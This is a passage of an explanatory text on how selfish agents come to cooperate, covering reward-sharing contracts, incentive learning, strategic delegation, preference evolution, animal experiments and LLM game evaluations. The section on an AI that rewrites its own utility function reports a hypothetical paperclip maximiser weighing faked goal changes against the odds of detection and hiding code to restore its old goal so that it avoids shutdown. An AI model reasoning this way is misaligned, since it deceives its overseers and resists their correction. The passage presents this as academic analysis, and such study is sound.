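The contract needs a currency that all agents value equally. It also needs some way to enforce the transfers, since an agent holding 5 points would rather keep them all. Willis and colleagues list several ways to enforce them. Courts can enforce legal contracts between people or companies, and a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, can make the payment automatically. Agents can also submit programs to play for them, and each program can inspect or simulate the others before it acts. Sometimes the wish to keep a good reputation is enough. Someone also has to measure the rewards, or an agent could hide part of what it earned.

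If agents can make binding contracts, they could agree directly to cooperate, and in the running game this would work as well as sharing rewards. Willis and colleagues prefer sharing rewards because in a longer game a contract about actions would have to specify what everyone must do in every situation, and such terms can be hard to write and enforce. With a contract about rewards, the agents agree once and then work out for themselves which actions are best.

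A selfish agent might prefer a one-sided contract, in which only it gives away a share of its reward. Suppose A commits to giving B 26% of its points. A still defects, but B now gets 1.3 points by cooperating and 1.26 by defecting, so B cooperates. A keeps 3.7 points, more than the 3 it would get from the mutual contract. Both agents do better than under mutual defection, but B gains only 0.3 points. If both agents offer this contract at once, each keeps 74% of its own points and receives 26% of the other's. This is equivalent to each putting a weight of about 0.35 on the other's points, and it turns the game into Chicken.

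In larger groups, an agent may do better by letting the others sign a contract without it. In the four-agent public goods game, suppose three agents agree to keep slightly less than half of their rewards and share the rest among themselves. All three then contribute everything, so the fourth gets 25 points by staying out and contributing nothing, but only 20 by joining. A contract that takes effect only if all four sign would solve this, because a refusal would leave everyone with 10 points. But if one agent refused, the other three would still gain by signing a contract among themselves, so they would have to rule out smaller contracts in advance.

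### Paying others to cooperate

An agent can also pay others for particular actions. If A defects in the running game, B loses 1 point by cooperating, so a payment of 1.1 points is enough to persuade B to cooperate. A ends with 3.9 points and B with 1.1. If A cooperates, it has to pay B more than 2 points to do the same, and ends with less than 1. So when only one agent can pay, it does best to pay its partner to cooperate and defect itself.

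If both can make binding offers, they can do better together. Suppose each offers the other 2.1 points for cooperating. Cooperating is then a dominant strategy for both, the payments cancel out, and each ends with 3 points. An agent that withdrew its offer would end with only 2.1, because its partner would go back to defecting.

Learning agents have to discover that such transfers of reward work. The simplest method, called gifting, adds an action that sends reward to another agent. Yang, Li and colleagues explain in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* why agents rarely learn to use it well. The giver loses reward at once, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many rounds of learning, usually in later games. Standard reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same game, so it counts the gift as a loss.

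Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent an incentive function, separate from its policy, that sets how much to pay the others for what they do. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play a game. Each receives its ordinary reward plus any incentives from the others.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of this combined reward.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
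4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to raise its own ordinary reward in the second game, minus a charge for the incentives it paid in the first.

In the last step, the giver works out how its incentives affected its own reward. It multiplies how much a small change in the incentive changed the recipient's policy by how much a small change in that policy changes the giver's reward. To calculate the first quantity, it needs to know how the recipient learns. In one version of LIO, agents estimate each other's policies from their actions instead of accessing the policies directly. This version learned more slowly but still solved the game that Yang and colleagues tested it on.

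In that game, Escape Room, one agent must pull a lever and lose 1 point so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary learners stayed where they were or rushed to the closed door, and their total reward was negative. Agents with gifting actions sometimes succeeded, but results varied widely between runs. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9. In a small version of Cleanup, one LIO agent learned to clean while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

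Yang and colleagues also tested a Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents lose 1 point each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 3 and the defector loses nothing. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate. When an LIO agent played against an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself, as expected from the arithmetic for the running game.

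These results show that a self-interested learner can find useful incentives, but they are weaker evidence that giving them leaves the learner better off. The penalty for giving incentives affects how the learner's incentive function is trained but not the reward that trains its policy, and the designer decides how heavily to weight that penalty. Recipients also can't refuse an incentive. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent might misuse its incentive function to exploit others.

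### Choosing the agent that plays for you

An owner who lets someone else play a game for them can choose a player with different preferences. Schelling (1980) discusses this in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on bargaining and threats first published in 1960. In one example, a rival picks a column of a payoff table and the owner then picks a row. Each cell gives the payoffs of the owner, the rival and a third person who makes no choice.

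| | Rival picks I | Rival picks II |
|---|---|---|
| Owner picks i | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Owner picks ii | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 0 |

The rival picks II because the owner's best reply is then ii, which gives the rival 5 and the owner 1. Threatening to answer II with i wouldn't work, because the rival knows the owner would lose by doing so. A third person always prefers i. If the owner irrevocably hands the decision to that person, the rival can get only 3 from column I or 2 from column II, so it picks I and the owner gets 5. Even if the owner has to pay the third person's 2 points, the owner keeps 3.

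Schelling describes commitment as visibly and irreversibly reducing some of one's own payoffs. An other-regarding term can serve the same purpose. Suppose B moves first in the running game and A sees B's move before choosing. B is selfish and knows A's utility function. The table compares three functions that A's owner could install.

| A's utility function | What A does | What B does | Points for A and B |
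|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | always defects | defects | 1, 1 |
| Weight w = 0.7 | always cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| Guilt g = 0.5, no envy | copies B | cooperates | 3, 3 |

Guilt lowers A's utility for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2.5, below the 3 it gets for cooperating. B can therefore trust A to return cooperation but can't exploit A. Even though B's utility function stays the same, a selfish owner would install guilt in A. The owner would not install w = 0.7, because an agent that cooperates whatever B does gives B no reason to cooperate.

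Owners can also gain by making their agents more aggressive. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied two firms whose owners care only about profit but can pay their managers for a mixture of profit and sales. In a simplified example, the price is 90 minus total output, each unit costs 30 to make, and each owner chooses the mixture that earns the most profit.

| Who rewards sales | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Profit of firms 1 and 2 |
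|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 20, 20 | 400, 400 |
| Owner 1 only | 30, 15 | 450, 225 |
| Both owners | 24, 24 | 288, 288 |

A manager who is rewarded for sales produces more, and the rival's manager, knowing this, produces less. Each owner therefore wants to reward sales, but if both do, both earn less than if neither did. When firms instead set prices for products that aren't identical, Fershtman and Judd find that owners discourage sales, because a manager who charges more encourages the rival to charge more too.

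In this model, each manager's pay depends only on their own firm's results. Fershtman and Judd note that paying a manager to raise a competitor's profit might be illegal, because it would help the firms collude. They add that each owner would want the rival's manager, but not their own, to be cooperative. A selfish owner has the same preference about w.

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when owners' contracts are common knowledge, suitable contracts can make any Pareto optimal outcome of the original game the only equilibrium of the game in which owners first choose contracts. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one such outcome. Selfish owners limited to simpler contracts may still end up like the two firms above.

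### What others need to see

An owner gains from delegation only if it changes what the rival does. Suppose owner 1 rewards sales, but firm 2's manager doesn't know this and still produces 20 units. Manager 1 then produces 27.5 units, and firm 1's profit falls from 400 to about 344. If the rival's behaviour won't change, an owner can do no better than have the manager maximise profit.

The economist Michael Katz proved in 1991 that a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with and without delegation if outsiders can't see the contracts. Koçkesen and Ok (2002) explain this result in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* and call it a serious problem for the theory because most real contracts are private.

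But a rival may know that someone has hired an agent even if the rival doesn't know the contract. In Koçkesen and Ok's example, a proposer can make a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives the proposer $1 and the responder $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person accepts the low offer, since $1 is better than nothing. The responder can instead hire an agent and pay it only if it rejects low offers and accepts high ones. A proposer who sees the agent but not its contract may reason that nobody would pay for an agent just to accept $1, and so make the high offer.

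If the proposer thinks the responder hired the agent by mistake or told the agent to accept anything, the low offer remains an equilibrium. Koçkesen and Ok argue that people don't usually hire someone by accident, and prove that under certain assumptions about beliefs the responder will always delegate if hiring is cheap enough. They also assume that the responder and the agent can't secretly renegotiate the contract once play begins.

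Others can also infer a utility function from behaviour. In *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, by Damer and Gini, two agents play a series of randomly generated games, each with 16 actions per player, and neither knows how much weight the other puts on its opponent's payoff. A learning agent starts with 400 guesses about the other agent's weight, its beliefs and how it chooses between equilibria. After each game, it gives more credence to the guesses that best predicted the other agent's move. It then sets its own weight 0.1 above its estimate of the other's, keeping it between 0 and 1.

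Two agents that do this raise each other's weights until they cooperate fully, while an agent facing a selfish opponent stops at about 0.1. In the running game, 0.1 is too low for the agent to cooperate with anyone, so the opponent cannot exploit it. The method requires reasonably stable opponents. When the opponent had more than a 5% chance per game of switching to a completely new weight, the agent could not learn the new weight in time.

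### Selection among utility functions

Evolution can favour a utility function without anyone choosing it. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth helped to pioneer in the early 1990s, individuals inherit preferences and act on them, and the material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, reviews three decades of this work. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* contrasts the indirect approach with the older, direct one, in which selection acts on actions instead of utility functions.

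Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, find that the answer depends on how players respond to each other. Actions are strategic complements if more from one player makes the other want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less. An invented example of complements has two partners who each choose an effort x. Each partner's payoff is

π_i = x_i·(3 + x_j − x_i).

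Two selfish partners each choose an effort of 3 and get 9 points. If A instead gives B's points a weight of w = 0.5, and B is selfish but knows A's weight, A raises its effort to 4.2 and B responds with 3.6. A then gets about 10.1 points and B about 13. Although B gains more, altruism can spread in a large population because A does better than a typical selfish individual, who plays with another selfish one and gets 9. If B doesn't know A's weight, B's effort stays at 3 and A gets only about 8.4 points.

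In the example of the two firms, their outputs are strategic substitutes. If one firm held back out of concern for its rival, the rival would produce more, so selection there favours aggression.

In the running game, a selfish agent defects whatever its partner's utility function is. An agent with w = 0.7 therefore earns less than selfish agents, even if everyone can see its weight. An agent with guilt g = 0.5 and no envy does better. When it recognises a selfish partner, both defect and get 1 point each, but two guilty agents that recognise each other can cooperate and get 3 each. If they do cooperate, guilty agents earn more on average than selfish agents and spread.

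Now suppose agents can't see each other's utility functions, and a share x of the population is guilty. A guilty agent cooperates only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its partner will too, so it cooperates if x is at least 2/3. It then earns 3x points on average, while a selfish agent earns 1 + 4x. Selfish agents earn more, so they spread until x falls below 2/3. The remaining guilty agents then defect too, and everyone gets 1 point.

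Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, prove general results of this kind. If individuals can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. This second result restricts only behaviour, so not every individual has to become selfish. The guilty agents in the example can survive because they now act exactly like selfish ones.

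Between these extremes, even a tiny chance of seeing others' preferences can matter. Dekel and colleagues find that it may destabilise an inefficient equilibrium that is stable when preferences are invisible. For example, agents that are indifferent between all outcomes can cooperate whenever they recognise their own kind, and defect otherwise, without acting against their utility functions. If each recognises the other with probability p, two of them average 1 + 3p − p² points. With p = 0.1 this is 1.29, while selfish agents still get 1.

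Visible preferences also give agents an incentive to fake them. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) lets the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. Under certain assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. In the running game, an agent gains 2 points by defecting from mutual cooperation, so the effective cost of deception would have to exceed 2 points for cooperation to be stable. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, considers blushing, a signal that is hard to fake. Blushing can give away a lie, but people who are known to blush have an advantage when others need to trust them.

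*Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2018) models animals that play a Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and learn by trial and error. Natural selection acts on how rewarding each of the four outcomes feels. Rewards that make animals enjoy mutual cooperation but dislike being exploited tend to be evolutionarily stable. Purely other-regarding rewards evolve only under special conditions, and selfish rewards that lead to constant defection can also succeed. As in the example of guilt, selection favours agents that cooperate only with those who cooperate back.

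### When like meets like

The results for invisible preferences assume that individuals meet at random. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 2013 that if similar individuals are more likely to meet, selection can favour unselfish preferences even when they are invisible. Relatives, for example, share inherited traits and often live near one another.

Let σ be the probability that an individual of a rare type meets its own type. In the running game, a rare cooperator among defectors earns 3σ on average, which is more than the defectors' 1 point when σ is above 1/3. A rare defector among cooperators earns 5 − 4σ on average, which is less than the cooperators' 3 points when σ is above 1/2.

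The Kantian utility function gives the same thresholds for κ, the weight on what an agent would earn if its partner acted as it does. Alger and Weibull prove that selection favours a κ equal to σ. An agent that is likely to meet its own kind does well by asking what would happen if its partner made the same choice, because its partner often will.

They stress that this differs from altruism. An agent with κ = 0.6 always cooperates in the running game at σ = 0.6, while an agent that puts a weight of w = 0.6 on its partner's points would defect against a cooperator.

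In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), individuals also choose whom to meet, so their preferences determine who pairs up as well as how they play. Types that want efficient outcomes and prefer partners like themselves can then seek each other out. If they can't see each other's types, they need a stronger preference for their own kind to pair up this way.

### An AI that rewrites its own utility function

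*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers discover that it has become about as intelligent as a human. They worry that it might one day turn them into paperclips, and ask what it can do to reassure them. The AI could promise to consider their welfare, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and the programmers would probably realise this. Instead, it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, because it calculates that this will lead to more paperclips than refusing would.

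Miller and colleagues identify three conditions for an AI to accept a changed utility function. The AI must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. The first condition can hold because the programmers respond to the utility function itself. An agent that maximises paperclips can therefore do better by changing its function than by just copying the behaviour the new function would produce.

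The programmers need to be able to detect a faked change of goal. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AI would make 1,000 paperclips if they left it running with its old goal, but there is a 90% chance that they would switch it off. It then expects to make 100. If they are certain to leave it on after a real change, and it would then make 500, accepting the change is better than keeping the old goal. But if it fakes the change, it makes 1,000 unless they catch it and switch it off, so faking is better than a real change if the chance of being caught is below 50%. The AI in the story decides against faking because it thinks the risk is too high.

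The AI could also make a real change but hide a program that later restores its old utility function. After the change, it would no longer want the old function back, so Miller and colleagues expect it to search its own code for such a program. Others would also worry about a hidden program and trust the change less. The AI's ability to rewrite itself could also make its reputation less valuable, because an AI that broke a promise could win back trust by changing its utility function again.

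Repeated changes to a utility function can defeat an agent's original purpose. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser each adopt a half-and-half utility function so that they can trust each other. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both agree, because they expect peace to bring enough extra thumbtacks to make up for losing every paperclip. The original paperclip maximiser judged each change an improvement by the utility function it had at the time, yet it now wants to destroy paperclips.

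To prevent this, the AI could have added a rule against any future change that would be worse by its original utility function. But its partner might then trust it less, since the AI might later use the rule to abandon thumbtacks. If many AIs compete for partners they need to survive, and each prefers the partner that cares most about its allies, they may all give up more and more of their original goals unless they can agree on a limit.

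The paperclip maximiser's reason for changing is selfish, because it considers only its original goal, but the utility function it adopts is not. The new function values the programmers' wishes even when they can no longer switch the maximiser off. In the running game where B moves first, a guilty A cooperates after B has cooperated, although it could take 5 points by defecting and B could do nothing about it. A's selfish owner would then like to make it defect, so B has to know that the owner can't intervene. By contrast, agents that share rewards under a contract or pay each other remain selfish, and cooperate only because it serves their own goals.

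The AI's original goal explains why it has its new utility function, but it doesn't follow that the AI still acts only for that goal. Similarly, someone who became a nurse for the salary doesn't necessarily look after patients only for the money. But the comparison works only if the old goal has no further control. If a hidden program can restore the old function, or a rule lets the old function veto later changes, the AI may care about its programmers only as long as that leads to more paperclips.

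## Cooperation as a by-product of self-interest

When selfish agents share rewards under a contract, they cooperate because the contract makes cooperation in their own interest. Selfish agents may also help without a contract, either because the helpful act is already the best one for them or because they expect something in return.

### How biologists classify helping

Natural selection favours traits that help an animal leave offspring, so biologists have long had to explain why animals help one another. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) classifies social behaviour by its effect on how many offspring each animal has.

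| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actor gains | mutual benefit | selfishness |
| Actor loses | altruism | spite |

Altruism in this sense depends on effects over a whole lifetime, so an animal that gives food away today and gets more back next month is not an altruist. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, an agent with weight w = 0.7 behaves altruistically towards a selfish partner because it gives up a point to help.

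West and colleagues reserve the word "cooperation" for behaviour that natural selection favours at least partly because it benefits the recipient. An elephant's dung feeds dung beetles, but the elephant would produce it anyway to get rid of waste, so this is not cooperation. Two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste are not cooperating either, but they would be if one evolved to produce more waste because this benefits the other, which then produces more in return.

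Here, "by-product cooperation" has a wider meaning that includes the elephant's behaviour. This meaning is useful when an observer sees one agent help another but doesn't yet know why.

Connor (1995), in *The Benefits of Mutualism*, describes three ways a benefit can pass from one organism to another. It can be a by-product of something the first organism does for itself. The second organism can take it, as a parasite does. Or the first can invest in the second, giving up something now because the investment tends to bring a larger return.

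Investing in relatives is advantageous because they share genes. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative if the helper loses less than r times what the relative gains, where r measures how closely the two are related. This has the same form as the condition on w, with relatedness in place of the weight a designer chooses.

Helping a stranger benefits the helper only if the stranger does something useful afterwards. In reciprocity, the stranger must give something up to return the favour, so it can cheat by not returning it. In what Connor calls pseudo-reciprocity, the help enables the stranger to do something for its own benefit that also benefits the helper, so the stranger gains nothing by cheating. Bshary, Zuberbühler and van Schaik, in *Why mutual helping in most natural systems is neither conflict-free*, give the example of a plant that releases chemicals when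 insects attack it. The chemicals guide wasps to the insects, and the wasps kill the insects by laying eggs in them. The wasps do this to provide for their own young, so the plant benefits without needing them to return a favour.

All these terms describe effects on reproduction and don't specify what the animal wants. West and colleagues stress the difference between the mechanism that produces a behaviour and the reason the behaviour persists. A monkey might groom another out of affection, even if affection evolved because groomed partners give support later.

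### A private gain from helping

A selfish agent cooperates in the running game if cooperating brings it enough points of its own. Suppose that a company and its rival use the same free software, and that a fault in it crashes both firms' products. The company may fix the fault for its own sake, and the rival gets the repair for nothing. In the table, each agent that cooperates receives a private gain of g points in addition to its usual payoff. (Here g has nothing to do with guilt.)

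| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 + g, 3 + g | g, 5 |
| A defects | 5, g | 1, 1 |

If B defects, A does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting when the gain g is at least 1. If B cooperates, g has to be at least 2. Cooperating is therefore a dominant strategy when g is 2, and strictly better than defecting when g is higher. When g is between 1 and 2, the game is Chicken.

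These are the same thresholds as for the fixed bonus k, because the private gain adds the same number to the same cells of the table. But a bonus changes the agent's utility function and not its points, so two cooperating agents still get 3 points each. A private gain of 2 changes the situation instead, so they get 5 points each and their utility functions are still U_i = π_i.

A's decision does not depend on B's payoff. If g is above 2, A cooperates whether this helps B, harms B or has no effect on B.

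Bshary and colleagues describe several animal examples. Seals swim closer together where great white sharks hunt, which makes each seal safer and also protects its neighbours. Groupers hunt alongside other predatory fish. Each fish positions itself to catch as much as it can and swallows its prey immediately, without sharing.

A selfish agent can also benefit when its partner does well. In some species, adults help raise young that are not their own, and West and colleagues explain that this can benefit the helpers because every member of a larger group survives better or finds more food. If A got an extra 2/3 of a point whenever B got a point, a selfish A would make the same choices as an agent with w = 2/3. A would then have a reason to care whether its help works, because its own gain would depend on B's.

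### Repetition, reputation and sanctions

Without a private gain or a stake in B, a selfish A can still cooperate if B will respond to what A does. Suppose they play the running game repeatedly, with probability δ of another round after each one. Each cooperates until the other defects, then always defects.

If A keeps cooperating, it expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). If A defects straight away, it gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

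δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

At δ = 0.5, the game lasts two rounds on average. At δ = 0.8, A expects 15 points from cooperating and 9 from defecting, but at δ = 0.3 it expects 4.3 from cooperating and 5.4 from defecting.

The agents must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, because nobody could retaliate afterwards. Defecting in the round before would then have no effect on the last, so both would defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even with δ above 0.5, cooperation is just one of the possible equilibria. Another is defection in every round, because an agent that expects the other always to defect does best by defecting too.

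Impatience has the same effect as a greater chance that the game will end. If there is an 80% chance of another round but A values points in the next round only 60% as much as points now, then δ is effectively 0.48, and A defects.

Tit-for-tat is milder than permanent retaliation. It starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose B plays it, and A defects once and then goes back to cooperating. A gains 2 points at first, but in the next round B defects while A cooperates, and A loses 3. A's defection is unprofitable only if δ is at least 2/3.

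That is also the weight w an agent needs to cooperate with a cooperator. The two values match because when A defects, B loses 3 points, and tit-for-tat makes A lose the same 3 points one round later. A selfish A facing tit-for-tat therefore gives B's loss a weight of δ, as if it cared about B.

Reputation works in a similar way when agents keep changing partners. Suppose A's later partners will always defect against it if they find out that it once defected against a cooperator. By defecting once, A gains 2 points now and risks losing 2 points in every later round. Defecting isn't worth it if the chance of being found out is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 25% at δ = 0.8.

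But A's partners need to know more than whether A has ever defected. If A defected to punish a cheat, they might mistake A for a cheat and punish it in turn. To tell the difference, they have to know whom A defected against and what that agent had done before.

Agents can also impose sanctions, such as a fine or a refusal to deal with a defector again. In the running example, a fine of 2 points for defecting makes cooperation dominant, just as a private gain of 2 does. But someone has to detect the defection and collect the fine. In a single game, a selfish B would not give up a point to punish A.

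Punishment can serve the punisher's self-interest if the punisher gains something from it. Stevens (2002), in *The Behavioral Ecology of Food Sharing*, observed chimpanzees and squirrel monkeys that had food while another animal begged for it. The owners shared more often when beggars harassed them, and beggars harassed owners when they stood to gain from it. Owners may lose less by giving up some food than by defending all of it.

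With repetition, reputation and sanctions, A's return depends on what another agent, B, does afterwards. If B has a poor memory, moves away or misreads A's action, A may not get the return. A private gain does not carry this risk, because A gets its points from the act itself.

### Blue jays in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Biologists can test how much this difference matters by rewarding animals with food. In 1995, Clements and Stephens found that blue jays did not cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but readily cooperated in a simpler game with no temptation to defect. *The economic basis of cooperation* (Stevens and Stephens, 2004) describes this result and extends it with a new apparatus.

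Each jay had two perches and three bins of food. If it chose the "cooperate" perch, its partner got the food in bins 1 and 2, and the jay got the food in bin 3. If it chose the "defect" perch, it got the food in bin 1 and the rest went to waste. With two pellets in bin 1, one in bin 2 and none in bin 3, two jays faced a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0 pellets. Food in bin 3 would be a private gain from cooperating, and more than two pellets there would make cooperating the dominant choice.

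Before each test, Stevens and Stephens put three pellets in bin 3 and nothing in the others. A jay could then feed itself only by choosing the "cooperate" perch, and its partner got nothing from that choice. The researchers continued this until both birds in a pair chose the perch in at least 75% of trials on three days running. After the switch to the Prisoner's Dilemma, both birds cooperated only 5% of the time in the last third of 1,700 trials. The jays had seemed to cooperate earlier only because choosing that perch fed them.

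In another test, all the food was in bin 2, so a jay could either feed its partner or waste the food. Towards the end, both jays cooperated in 54% of trials, compared with the 25% expected if each chose at random. The jays gave up nothing by helping, so this test doesn't show whether they would have given up food for each other.

In an earlier study, jays kept cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma under special conditions. Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let one bird in each of eight pairs choose freely and made the other either always defect or play tit-for-tat. The free bird's payoffs were 6, 4, 2 and 0 pellets. With these payoffs, permanent retaliation and tit-for-tat can each sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.5.

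Stephens and colleagues also varied when the jay could eat. In some tests it got its food after every round. In others the pellets collected in a transparent box that opened after every fourth round, so defecting for a quick gain did not let the jay eat sooner. Cooperation stayed high only when the partner played tit-for-tat and the food accumulated. When the partner played tit-for-tat but the food came immediately, three of the eight birds kept cooperating and the other five gradually stopped. With a partner that always defected, cooperation fell towards zero whether or not the food accumulated.

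The programmed partner received two pellets per round whatever the free bird did, so the free bird's cooperation never gave its partner more food. The free bird gained from cooperating only because its partner copied its last move. The result is therefore a good example of instrumental cooperation, and it suggests why such cooperation is hard to find in animals. Stephens and colleagues cite estimates that a one-second delay can halve the value of food to an animal. A jay that impatient has an effective δ well below the threshold unless something also delays the reward for defecting.

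A later analysis weakens this explanation. Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2006), in *Effects of temporal clumping and payoff accumulation on impulsiveness and cooperation*, report that jays were most likely to cooperate in the first of each group of four rounds. Cooperation then dropped, and it dropped further when food did not accumulate. They suggest that much of the difference found in 2002 may come from the first round of each group. We would not expect that round to stand out so much if the jays were simply weighing the total from all four.

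Rats did better in *High mutual cooperation rates in rats learning reciprocal altruism* (Delmas, Lew and Zanutto, 2019), reaching 85% mutual cooperation when trained against a tit-for-tat opponent, with food as the reward and a time-out as the penalty. Bshary and colleagues list a few convincing cases of reciprocity outside the laboratory, such as vampire bats that feed one another, but note that many biologists consider it rare in animals other than humans.

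### Selfish agents in software

Early deep-learning agents also cooperated or fought depending on which earned them more reward. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) compares the apple-gathering game described earlier, in which an agent can knock out its rival with a beam, with Wolfpack, a game that rewards hunting together. Agents with larger neural networks, which can learn more complex strategies, used the beam more often at every level of scarcity, but in Wolfpack they were less likely to hunt alone. Greater ability therefore made selfish agents more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in the other.

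Language models allow a broader test, because the same model can play any game described to it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 four social dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, and told each model to maximise its own points. In games played only once, five of the models defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games.

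Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation rational for selfish players. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, they simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Why cooperating can pay | All models equally common | After selection |
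|---|---|---|---|
| None | it does not | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | the same partner can retaliate | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | later partners can retaliate | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | later partners can retaliate | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | a mediator protects those who use it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | players pay each other for their actions | 80% | 100% |

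A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates the choice to it, following a plan that all players know. In the running game, it could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 points by delegating and at most 1 by playing for itself. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, so A does as well as if it had defected itself. A therefore never does worse by delegating.

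The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. These two mechanisms may have worked best because their rules set the return for cooperating. A contract that awards A more than 2 points for cooperating in effect gives it a private gain. With repetition or reputation, a model has to predict how others will react, and in the first mixed populations some of them reacted badly.

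Reputation in particular failed to work as intended. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though this weakened the incentive to protect a reputation. Under repetition, cooperation differed little between a 70%, 80% and 90% chance of another round. This fits the theory, because all three are above the 50% threshold for the Prisoner's Dilemma used.

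Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2, one of the six models, classify the players' written reasoning. The most common reasons were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. Since the instructions set a selfish goal, this is evidence that models can identify when cooperation serves such a goal, but it is little evidence of what they would do without those instructions.

### Cooperating with a similar agent

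Two copies of the same program may well make the same choice, which can give a selfish agent another reason to cooperate. Suppose A is considering switching its move and assigns probability s to B reasoning the same way and making the same switch. The thresholds are then the same as for agents that tend to meet their own type. If A expects both to cooperate, it gains nothing by defecting when s is at least 0.5. If it expects both to defect, it gains by cooperating when s is above 1/3.

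This cooperation isn't a by-product, because A gains only if B cooperates too. It isn't reciprocity either, because B chooses without seeing A's choice. The reasoning behind it is controversial. Under evidential decision theory, A should treat its own choice as evidence about B's, but under causal decision theory, A should consider only what its choice can cause. Since A's choice has no effect on B's, causal decision theory implies that A should defect, however similar they are.

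In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%, before a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but went back to defecting at higher levels. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every level.

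The models' written reasoning was again mostly about their own payoff and rarely about the total for both players. As the stated similarity rose, the models increasingly treated the other player's choice as matching theirs rather than as independent. GPT 5.4 mini tended to argue, in line with causal decision theory, that it had no control over the other player.

This cooperation is only as reliable as the similarity score. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which don't help predict how another agent will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated the score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. In the running example, an agent that trusts a meaningless score can end up with 0 points while its partner gets 5.

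Similarity scores based on the models' actual answers to test questions gave mixed results. When Kundu and colleagues calculated the scores from answers about moral dilemmas, the models achieved about 73% of the possible gain from cooperation. With scores from a difficult knowledge test, on which their answers differed widely, they achieved about 2%. When the models judged their own similarity, they achieved 40% to 80%, depending on the test and on what they saw of each other's answers.

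### Whether by-product cooperation is worse

The points B gets from A's help are worth just as much to B when A is only looking after itself. By-product cooperation also doesn't require B to trust A, keep a record of what A has done or threaten to retaliate. Nobody has to change A's utility function or check that a change was real. As long as A's private gain stays above 2 points, A does better by cooperating, even with a partner that always defects.

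Its main weakness is that A helps only as much as suits A. Suppose the shared software has ten faults, each of which costs 1 point to fix and loses the rival 5 points if nobody fixes it. If left unfixed, three of the faults would each lose the company more than 1 point, and the other seven wouldn't affect it. A selfish company fixes only those three. A company that gave the rival's losses a weight of just over 0.2 would fix all ten, spending 7 more points and saving the rival 35. The selfish company would also choose a repair that broke the rival's product if it was slightly cheaper than one that did not.

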